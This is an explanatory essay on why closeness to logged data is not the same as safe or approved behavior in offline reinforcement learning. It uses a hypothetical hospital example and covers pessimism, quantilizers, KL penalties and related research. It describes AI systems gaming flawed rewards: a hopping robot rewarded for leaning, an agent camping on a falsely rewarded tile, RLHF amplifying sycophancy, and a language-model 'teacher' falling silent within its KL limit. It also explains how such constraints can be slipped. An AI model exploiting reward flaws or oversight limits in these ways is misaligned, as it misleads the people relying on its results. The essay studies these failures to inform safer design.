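# Why Being Supported by the Data Is Not the Same as Being Acceptable

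## Data support and acceptability as separate properties

Many AI systems learn how to act from records of what people or other systems did. They tend to behave unpredictably where those records contain few examples, so engineers have built many safeguards, called out-of-distribution defenses, that detect, penalize or forbid behavior far from the data. A system predicts outcomes poorly when it has few examples to learn from, so it does better to stay where its predictions are good.

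That reasoning concerns the quality of estimates, not whether the recorded behavior was good. If doctors, recruiters or moderators commonly did something harmful, the records contain many examples of it, and a defense that checks only for closeness to the data will allow it.

### Logged data, support and coverage

Over several years, a hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 adults with the same serious infection and similar test results. Its doctors give 540 an older antibiotic, 455 a newer antibiotic, and 5 a drug that few of the doctors have ever used. The older antibiotic cures the infection but leaves some patients with permanent hearing loss, which tends to appear after they have gone home. The newer one cures the infection equally well without damaging hearing. The setting is plausible, since researchers have trained dosing systems on real intensive-care records of sepsis.

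The hospital's files are logged data, which are records of situations, the actions people or systems took in them, and often what followed. The behavior policy is the pattern of decisions that produced the data, here the doctors' prescribing habits. Support is the set of situation-action pairs that the behavior policy produces with more than zero probability, so an action can have support in one situation and not in another. If doctors prescribe penicillin every day but never to a patient with a known allergy, penicillin for an allergic patient has no support.

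Coverage is the number of examples the data contain of a given action in a given situation, so it is a matter of degree. The rarely used drug is inside the support because doctors sometimes chose it, but five patients are thin coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "out-of-distribution" only for actions strictly outside the support and for situations absent from the dataset. In practice, researchers can see only the counts, not the behavior policy's probabilities. A treatment that doctors choose once in 5,000 cases has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 1,000 records. The working sense of "out-of-distribution" therefore also includes actions so rare in the data that estimates are unreliable.

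Most of the technical work on such defenses comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a decision policy from logged data without trying out actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) motivates this approach by noting that a medical system cannot test arbitrary treatments on patients to see what happens. The system learns to maximize a number called the reward. In the invented hospital, the reward is 1 if the infection has gone within thirty days and 0 if it has not.

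### Why defenses stay near the data

Suppose the rarely used drug really cures 60% of patients, against 80% for either antibiotic. There is still about an 8% chance that all five patients who received it recovered, giving it a perfect record. With thirty such drugs, each given to five patients, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 91%, and a program that picks the highest average will then pick a worse drug. Choosing the highest average favors drugs whose records overstate how well they work.

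*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a starker case. One of 1,000 actions succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time, and the dataset contains one trial of each. The probability that at least one bad action succeeded on its only trial is above 99.99%. Any such action has a perfect average, while the good action almost certainly has some failures, so the naive rule almost never picks the good action despite the abundant data on it.

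The example illustrates a general asymmetry, which Buckman and colleagues prove as a bound on how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting estimates. Underestimates do little damage if at least one good option has a roughly correct score. Overestimates are worse, because one badly inflated score can lead the decision-maker to choose the wrong option. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble their example, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and few of them have much data.

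The problem gets worse when decisions are made in sequence. A common learning rule estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value available in the next situation, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ discounts the future and Q is the estimate. If the estimate for some untried action in the next situation is too high, the maximum selects it and the error enters the current estimate. An offline learner, unlike one that can act, cannot correct the error by trying the action. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that if a policy can produce unfamiliar actions with wrongly inflated values, it will learn to produce them. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one of many recent attempts to reduce this problem.

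Pure imitation of the data would avoid most of this. But *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an imitator often cannot do better than the people it imitates, which is a problem when they were not experts. Most methods therefore compromise. Some restrict the learner to actions similar to those in the data. Others use pessimism, which means giving an action a lower score when there is less data on it. Both approaches let the learner improve on past behavior, but only by choosing among actions for which there is evidence.

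### Safe, endorsed and acceptable

None of this depends on how the recorded actions affected people in ways the reward does not measure. We need two more terms to discuss those effects.

Behavior is safe if it does not cause the harms in question, whether or not anyone approves of it. It is endorsed if those entitled to set the standard approve of it after considering it. In a hospital, those people might be the patient, a medical committee or a regulator, depending on the decision. Doctors prescribed the older antibiotic 540 times, perhaps because it was cheap and the ward stocked it. Those prescriptions are evidence of habit, but only weak evidence of what the same doctors would approve after considering the hearing tests.

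Harmlessness and approval don't always go together. A hospital might run genetic tests on leftover blood samples without asking the patients, which injures no one but which the patients and the regulator would still reject. A committee can also approve, in good faith, a drug whose harm nobody has yet measured. "Acceptable" can loosely mean either harmless or approved, which works well enough when the two go together. We can assume they do in the invented hospital, where the official guideline already prefers the newer antibiotic. Data support and acceptability then combine in four ways.

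| | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The data support it | The newer antibiotic, which 455 patients received | The older antibiotic, which 540 patients received and which damages hearing |
| The data do not support it | A new drug that went on sale after the records end, and that did better than both antibiotics in trials elsewhere | Ten times the normal dose of either antibiotic, which no doctor at the hospital would order |

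A defense that measures closeness to the data gives the right answer on the newer antibiotic and the overdose, but it wrongly passes the older antibiotic and wrongly blocks the new drug. The block deprives patients of a better treatment. It is still reasonable in one sense, because a system with no records of a drug has no basis for prescribing it, and the trial evidence lies outside anything the system learned from. But neither the new drug's block nor the older antibiotic's pass is evidence of whether the treatment is good.

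### A penalty on 1,000 records

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies a pessimistic rule that takes each action's average recorded reward, subtracts a penalty that shrinks the more often the action was recorded, and picks the action with the highest result. A simple version of the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the action was recorded. Suppose both antibiotics have a cure rate of 80%, and all five patients on the rarely used drug recovered.

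| Treatment | Records | Recorded cure rate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antibiotic (harmful) | 540 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.757 |
| Newer antibiotic (sound) | 455 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.753 |
| Rarely used drug | 5 | 1.00 | 0.447 | 0.553 |

The penalty works as designed on the drug with the lucky record, moving it from first place to last. But it barely distinguishes between the antibiotics, and it penalizes the harmful one slightly less only because doctors chose it more often. The difference is only 0.004, but when the recorded cure rates tie, it determines which one is chosen.

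The penalty is not the only cause of this result. If the reward counted hearing loss, and so gave the newer antibiotic an advantage of even one percentage point, the newer antibiotic would rank first. That correction would come from a specification, meaning any statement of what people want or forbid, such as a rule, a label or a measured outcome. The penalty would contribute nothing to the correction, and a strong enough penalty can undo it. The version of the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze is about twice as large as the simple one for these numbers, which changes little. But they point out that as the weight on the penalty grows without limit, the rule ends up picking the most frequent action. Even if the newer antibiotic had a five-point advantage, a penalty about thirteen times the simple one would put the older antibiotic back in first place.

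Picking the most frequent action can work well. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the rule's expected loss falls exponentially with the amount of data if the best action makes up more than half of the records. Below half, the rule can fail completely, and in the hospital the sound treatment makes up only 45.5% of the records.

More data of the same kind would not help either. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the penalties fall to about 0.014, 0.015 and 0.141, and the older antibiotic still has the smallest. The estimates improve, but they still reflect the same habit. Theoretical results on pessimism have the same limit, because they bound how much less reward the chosen action earns than a well-covered alternative, and the reward may leave out the harm. Other formal guarantees do bound harm, but only to a multiple of what past behavior caused, so they are reassuring only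 if that harm was small.

### When density stands in for safety

Some published work conflates data support with acceptability. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, AAAI 2026) presents a method called density-aware safety perception. It is meant for agents that a push or a mistake has carried into an unfamiliar state, and was tested on simulated robots. For each possible action, the method predicts the next state, s′, and estimates how densely the logged data populate it. It then adds a density bonus to the usual estimate of reward. The bonus is the expected value of log d(s′), where d(s′) reflects how often the behavior policy visited s′.

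Jiang and colleagues aim to keep the agent in, or return it to, "in-distribution (safe) regions", and they present the density score as a measure of safety. The score does not use a list of harms or a record of anyone's approval. The method performs well on a standard set of simulated movement tasks, averaging 89.0 points against 86.2 for the best of nine rivals. There is less evidence that the score measures safety. Jiang and colleagues compare "safe" actions, taken from a well-trained policy, with "unsafe" actions, a series of random ones. On one simulated robot, the safe actions score 0.64 and the unsafe ones 0.38.

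The test uses random actions in place of unsafe ones, so it shows only that the score can distinguish familiar outcomes from unfamiliar ones. One type of dataset in the same benchmark records random behavior, and random actions would probably have scored as safe against it. In the hospital example, if each treatment led to its own distinct recorded state, the log densities would be about −0.62 for the older antibiotic, −0.79 for the newer one and −5.30 for the rarely used drug. The published method clips the score at a threshold, so the two antibiotics might score the same, and neither the clipped nor the unclipped score penalizes the harmful one.

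Mao and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. They argue that it is a mistake to steer an agent back toward all recorded states alike when many of the records show poor performance, so their method steers toward recorded states with high estimated reward. This addresses poor performance that the reward measures, but not hearing loss that nobody recorded.

There is a fair case for equating density with safety, at least in some settings. Jiang and colleagues argue that decisions in dense regions rest on sufficient data, which is the statistical argument again. A better reason draws on the observation by Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that data in robotics and healthcare usually come from qualified decision-makers, or that someone steps in before a catastrophe. Where that holds, disasters are rare in the records, and staying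 near the records tends to avoid them. A walking robot in a state its logs never contain may well be falling. Bista reasons similarly about a communications network whose logs come mostly from a cautious controller, and rates imitating that controller "very safe", though the same chapter warns that offline training does not guarantee safe deployment. The strength of the argument depends on which harms the decision-makers took care to avoid. The hospital's doctors would never have ordered a tenfold dose, but that caution did not protect their patients' hearing.

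Careful recording can make unsafe states look safe. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe operators who stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state shows no collision, although the robot's momentum would have caused one a few steps later. Methods that treat all recorded states as equally safe can then steer a robot into positions where it can no longer avoid a crash.

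Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) write in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that keeping a policy near its data makes value estimates more reliable, but "such constraints do not imply safety", because standard offline methods do not assume that the dataset excludes unsafe states. Their own method also stays close to a behavior policy, but it assumes that this policy stays within a safe set determined by predefined safety constraints. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires knowledge of which states are unsafe, in addition to the dataset. In the invented hospital, someone would have to add hearing loss to the unsafe states, using follow-up tests that the 1,000 records do not include.

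## Quantilizers and other guarantees that measure harm against past behavior

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so some researchers have looked for limits that also hold for unlisted harms. Jessica Taylor proposed one in a 2016 paper on quantilizers, a kind of decision-maker. Taylor proved that for any kind of harm, the amount a quantilizer is expected to cause is at most a fixed multiple of the amount ordinary behavior causes.

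### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted distribution of actions that designers want a system to stay close to. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The designers also supply a proxy score, an imperfect measure of how good each action is.

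The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score. It keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of ordinary behavior. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best-scoring action in the base distribution.

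The random choice protects against errors in the score. MIRI imagines a system that is meant to make money on the stock market, with a score that doesn't account for market crashes. If causing a crash is the most profitable plan, a system that maximizes the score will cause one. A quantilizer will rarely do so if crashes are rarely caused by the people whose behavior it samples from.

The bound takes two steps to derive. Suppose an action has base probability p. If it falls within the top fraction, the quantilizer takes it with probability p/q, and if it falls outside, with probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which can be zero but not negative. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, and every term in that sum is at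 most 1/q times its old value:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The derivation doesn't use any facts about c, so the bound covers both unsafe and unendorsed behavior. For example, c could count injuries or breaches of a rule that harm nobody.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any method of choosing that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base level, whatever the harm turns out to be. All the harm might come from a single action, and the designer doesn't know which, so no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability. The best policy under that cap gives the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

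### Rare harm and common harm

Suppose a sales team's calls form the base distribution, revenue is the proxy score, and q = 0.1. In 0.1% of those calls, the seller threatens the customer. If threats bring in more money than anything else, a system that maximized revenue would threaten every customer. Even then, the quantilizer makes threats in at most 1% of its calls.

Suppose instead that 8% of calls mislead the customer about the price, and that all of these calls rank in the top tenth for revenue. Misleading calls then make up 80% of the top tenth, so the quantilizer misleads 80% of customers. This is exactly the maximum the bound allows (10 × 8%), so the guarantee holds even though the share of misleading calls has risen from 8% to 80%. If 10% or more of the base calls were misleading, the bound would allow the quantilizer to mislead every customer.

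The designer can choose a larger q, but that helps only up to a point. To keep a harm with base rate h from exceeding a tolerable rate t, q must be at least h/t. With a tolerance of 1%, q = 0.1 is enough for threats. Misleading calls would need q = 8, but q cannot exceed 1, and even q = 1, which is pure imitation, misleads 8% of customers.

A better score would rank the misleading calls lower, and the quantilizer would then drop them. But this only works if enough of the calls are honest. If 95% of the team's calls were misleading, at least half of the top tenth would be misleading under any ranking.

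How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter. A common approximation is to draw n actions from the base distribution and choose the one with the highest score. This gives a similar bound, because no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With ten draws, threats again stay below 1%, while misleading calls rise from 8% to about 57% if they always outscore honest ones.

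Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If a harm arises only from a particular combination of two decisions, and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each one separately, the combination can become 100 times as likely, or 1,000 times with three decisions. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

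### What the demonstrators must get right

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the assumption behind the bound more formally. True performance is the explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, plus an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its explicit reward minus k/q. If a misleading call does 10 units of unrecorded damage, the sales team's 8% rate gives k = 0.8, and a 0.1-quantilizer can lose up to 8 units per call on average.

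The guarantee is useful only if k is small. The post *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that it is by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some possible failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This is reasonable for mistakes that teachers recognize, but less reasonable for a harm that has become routine, because people often don't think of a routine practice as a mistake. Using the older antibiotic in the invented hospital was a routine practice of this kind.

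Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Systems that maximized the flawed reward did badly on the true goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

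*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a test in a small grid where one tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learner spent almost all its time on that tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward but much more true reward. The false reward was on a single tile, so the test resembles the threatening calls more than the misleading ones.

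### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually keep a system near its base distribution with a penalty rather than a hard limit. The system maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its policy π departs from the base π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions a drawn from π. A larger β holds the system closer to the base.

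The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

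Suppose a harmful action has base probability 0.3, harmless actions share the other 0.7, and the harmful action earns 1 more unit of reward than the harmless ones. With β = 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of exp(2), about 7.39. Its weight is then 2.22, against 0.70 for the harmless actions, so its probability rises to 2.22/2.92, or about 0.76. The table shows the same calculation for other cases with β = 0.5.

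| Base probability of the harmful action | It earns 1 more | It earns the same | It earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The penalty keeps the probability of the rare harmful action below 1%, even when the reward favors it, but gives little protection against the common one. When the reward is neutral, the common action stays exactly as likely as it was, whatever the value of β. Its probability falls only when the reward counts against it, and a stronger penalty then makes it fall less. With β = 2 instead of 0.5, the harmful action in the bottom right cell would keep a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.05.

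More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing reward under a KL penalty makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior has a positive covariance with the exponential of the scaled reward in the base policy's outputs. Good and bad behaviors alike therefore become more common if the reward tends to favor them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the kind of failure that the penalty handles well. The worst of three outputs has a base probability of only 0.02 but the highest reward, 0.64. The best output has a base probability of 0.49 and a reward of 0.62. With β = 0.5, the formula raises the worst output's probability only from 0.02 to about 0.024. The worst output would become more likely than the best only if β fell below about 0.006.

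*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a test with the opposite result. The test starts from a base distribution with an average true reward of 0.31 and limits how far a policy may tilt away from it. Under one flawed proxy, the policy at the limit has a true reward of 0.60. Under the same limit but a different proxy, which overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base, true reward falls to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87.

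This makes β hard to choose. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that errors in the reward do more damage as the penalty weakens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the base supports. A strong penalty limits the damage from reward errors but preserves more of whatever the base already did.

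### What pessimistic learning guarantees

Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning offers guarantees about reward instead of harm. A well-known example is conservative Q-learning, introduced by Aviral Kumar and colleagues in 2020. During training, it lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favors and raises those of actions in the data. In its simplest version, each estimate settles at its usual value minus α(μ/π_b − 1). Here μ is the probability that the policy under evaluation takes the action, π_b is the same probability for the behavior policy, and α sets the strength of the correction.

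Suppose the policy under evaluation in the invented hospital gives each of the three drugs to a third of patients, and α = 0.01. The rarely used drug, with its lucky record, drops from 1.00 to about 0.34. The newer antibiotic goes from 0.800 to 0.803 and the older one to 0.804, so the older, harmful drug again ranks first.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough correction keeps the method from overestimating the value of its own policy. Related results show that pessimistic learners come close to the best policy that the data cover well. The argument is short when there is only one decision. Suppose each action's recorded average reward differs from its true average by no more than its penalty. An action's score, meaning its recorded average minus its penalty, is then never above its true reward and never more than two penalties below it. The chosen action has the highest score,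 so:

true reward of the chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of any alternative ≥ true reward of that alternative − 2 × the alternative's penalty

The learner's expected reward is therefore below that of any alternative by at most twice the alternative's penalty, which is small when the data cover that alternative well. With the same simple penalty as before, the hospital's cure rate can be at most about nine percentage points lower than with the newer antibiotic. Giving every patient the older antibiotic easily meets that standard, since the reward counts only cures.

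The same scores show when a supported harm survives. Compare a harmful action with a harmless alternative. Let D be the harmful action's advantage in recorded reward, and let F be its advantage in familiarity, meaning the alternative's penalty minus its own. If the designer subtracts a charge for the harm from the reward, the harmless action wins only when:

charge > D + F

This test can fail to rule out a supported harm for two reasons: the reward may include too small a penalty for the harm, or none, or the data may contain no good alternative, which makes D or F very large. For the two antibiotics, D + F is about 0.004, so a tiny penalty is enough. If the hospital had never used the newer antibiotic, and the rarely used drug had cured three of its five patients, D would be 0.20 and F about 0.40. The average penalty per patient would then have to be worth more than 60 percentage points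 of cure rate. If the data contained no alternative at all, no penalty would be large enough.

The same inequality applies to the KL penalty. The harmless action becomes more likely than the harmful one once the charge exceeds D + F, where F is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the harmful action's probability to the harmless action's under the base.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

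Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a stronger guarantee for harms that have never happened. Their idealized agent acts in the world instead of learning from a fixed set of records, and it can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human.

The agent weights many candidate models of the world by how well they have predicted events so far. It selects the models with the most weight until they cover a set share of the total, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

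Cohen and Hutter prove that as the share approaches 100%, the probability that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event approaches zero. The designers don't need to describe the event. For any event E, within broad limits on how hard E is to detect, one candidate model agrees with reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can count against this model, so it stays credible. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore assigns a worst case of zero to any plan that causes E, and either finds another plan or asks the mentor.

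The proof depends on E never having happened. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so the first occurrence of E refutes the model that predicted zero reward. After that, the theorem gives no protection against E. It also excludes events that the mentor causes. If the mentor were a doctor at the invented hospital, the doctor could cause the first case of hearing loss, and the guarantee would not cover later cases.

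Harm that the mentor sometimes causes can even become more common. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 1/2. The agent learns to choose the higher-reward action more than half the time. This is an improvement if the reward is right, but if that action causes harm that the reward omits, the agent causes more of that harm than the mentor did. The performance guarantee is also only about reward, ensuring that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's.

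The agent is a mathematical ideal, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version of it.

### When the base is a learned imitation

These bounds compare a system with its base distribution, but nobody can write down the full distribution of trusted human actions. Developers instead train a model to imitate people and use that model as the base. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) argues that staying close to the imitation is a weaker safeguard than staying close to the people themselves.

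Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action. Limited data can't rule the action out, so an imitator trained on that data might give it a probability of 1 in 20,000. This hardly affects the imitator's accuracy as a predictor. But an agent that takes the action every time has a KL divergence from the imitator of only log(20,000), or about 9.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The agent's divergence from the trusted person is infinite, yet a limit of 10 nats measured against the imitator would allow it.

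Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator that gives more weight to behavior with a short description. After an unprecedented event, some policy always achieves a near-maximal score with limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, not directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

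They also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. In a simulated conversation, the unmodified model played a student and a trained copy played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The unmodified model was also the base, and training capped the teacher's total KL divergence from it at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

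With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used very little of the KL limit. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway toward silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat version's 85% of the time. A limit of 10 nats roughly allows any behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence.

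The experiment shows how a learner can turn something very rare in the base into its usual behavior while its total divergence from the base stays small. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person assigns it, and asks for help when the models disagree. With high probability, a policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the real person. Building a practical version is an open problem. Even a perfect version would only limit how far the agent departs from the person, whom Cohen and colleagues trust only to avoid the particular outcomes they want to prevent. If the person routinely caused some other harm, the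 limit would allow the agent to cause it too.

### Why a modest, known harm is still worth bounding

A defender of these methods can accept all of this and still want the bound. In the sales team example, it limited the threats to 1% of customers instead of all of them. Many organizations already tolerate a small, measured rate of harm, and they can plan for a known multiple of that rate.

The bound is most useful when people know how often harm occurs but not which actions cause it. Suppose a clinic knows from injury claims that one prescription in 5,000 leads to a serious injury, but can't tell which prescribing choices are responsible. So it can't forbid those choices or penalize them in the reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would still keep the expected injury rate to at most one in 2,500, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep it to at most one in 500.

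This argument requires a reliable estimate of the base harm. MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution. The clinic's claims might capture sudden reactions well but miss hearing loss that patients notice months later and never connect to the drug. The quantilizer would still limit the expected harm from that hearing loss to a multiple of its base level, but the clinic would not know the base level.

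## Agents that behaved well after training on the wrong reward

Staying close to past behavior works best when that behavior was good, and it sometimes works even when the reward is wrong. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained agents offline on rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the reverse of the intended ones. Many agents behaved well anyway, and some did better than agents trained on the right reward. These results are the strongest experimental evidence for relying on data support, because the good behavior could not have come from the reward.

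### The experiments

The clearest results came from a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper, whose task is to move forward as fast as it can without falling. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The true reward gives points for staying up and for moving forward.

Li and colleagues took existing records of such runs and either set the reward to zero at every step, drew it at random between 0 and 1, or reversed its sign, so that the robot lost points for staying up and moving forward. They then trained agents with five offline algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Two others, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, does not explicitly maximize reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, including those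 for other simulated robots.

The table gives some of the scores for ATAC, on a scale where random behavior scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Records | Recorded runs | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged walker, partly trained | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
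| Hopper, many stages of training | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert runs | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. The imitator averaged 541 steps and the agent with the true reward 808, while all three agents with a wrong reward averaged more than 997. The effect appeared even when the training data came from a hopper that moved at random and fell after about 22 steps. With the reversed reward, ATAC kept the hopper upright for an average of 959 steps. Its score was only 30.5, roughly what a hopper earns by standing still that long, but training with the true reward gave a score of 5.6.

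Agents trained on the wrong rewards did badly in the last row. A half-cheetah cannot end a run by falling, so every run lasts 1,000 steps, and good and bad runs are equally easy to continue. Results in the third row fall in between, because those records contain many ways to stay upright. PSPI with the reversed reward kept the hopper upright there for all 1,000 steps but scored 31.0, against 101.4 with the true reward, apparently because it had not learned to move forward.

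Two details of the method affect how to interpret the scores. Li and colleagues used the true score to choose settings such as the strength of pessimism, trying up to four combinations for each dataset and reward, which someone without the true reward could not do. They also deleted the records of falls before training on the wrong rewards, and this deletion hurt some algorithms. Conservative Q-learning scored 2.0 on the walker with zero reward, against 81.4 with the true reward, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward after the same deletion, so its failure with zero reward is weak evidence about wrong rewards. The deletion hardly changed ATAC's score with the true reward.

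Li and colleagues found a similar effect in some of 15 robot-arm tasks. In a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the reversed reward 92%. In a drawer-opening task, however, imitation succeeded 88% of the time and ATAC with zero reward only 35%. The researchers had changed these tasks so that a run ended when the arm succeeded. In the original version all runs last 500 steps, and the researchers note that data from runs of equal length generally lack the bias that made the wrong rewards work.

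### How shortened recordings teach an agent to avoid lava

In a small grid world that illustrates the mechanism, an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for other moves. In 100 of the 500 recordings, the agent goes straight to the key and stays there. The other 400 end when it touches the lava.

An imitator that copies the most common action walks into the lava. A pessimistic method called PEVI takes the best route to the key, whether it learns from the true reward or any of the three wrong ones. It works backward from the last step, subtracting a penalty of β/√n for an action with n records. If a recording stops early, PEVI gives the missing part a very low value.

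Suppose the reward is zero everywhere, β is 0.1, the two routes separate at the first step, and the lava is five steps away. The key route has 100 records at each of its 20 steps, so its penalties total 20 × 0.1/√100 = 0.20 and its score is −0.20. The lava route has 400 records at each of its first five steps, so their penalties total only 0.025. But its recordings stop with 15 steps left, and PEVI's rule gives those steps a value of −2.5. The lava route therefore scores about −2.53, and PEVI picks the key route, even though the lava route is four times as common and the reward does not penalize lava.

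### A constraint on leaving the data

Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long run a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the following problem:

maximize the expected total recorded reward, subject to the expected total of c(s, a) being zero

Here c(s, a) is 1 if action a has no support in state s, and 0 if it does. This constraint arises without the designers writing it down, because the records don't show what happens after unsupported actions, and a pessimistic learner has to do well even if those actions are terrible. For example, each unsupported action might carry a large penalty, and a policy that does well in that case must rarely take them.

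According to the summary on the project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, Li, Misra and colleagues prove the effect for nine algorithms. The constraint only requires actions to be supported by the data, so it does not penalize a harmful action that appears there.

Whether the constraint produces good behavior depends on what Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Data have this bias if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, under any of the wrong rewards in question, also earns close to the best possible true reward. If the shortfall is at most ε, the strength of the bias is 1/ε. They estimate it by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between the best return and the worst return after training on the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best return, the scores in the table give about 12 for the first hopper dataset and 1.7 for the half-cheetah.

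Positive bias can arise because people stop bad runs early, as in the grid world. It can also arise when an expert produced all the data, because an agent can then stay within the data only by acting like the expert. But if the expert sometimes makes bad choices, the data support those choices too, and the bias can disappear.

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. The result also assumes that the data cover the best policy.

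### Tests since 2023

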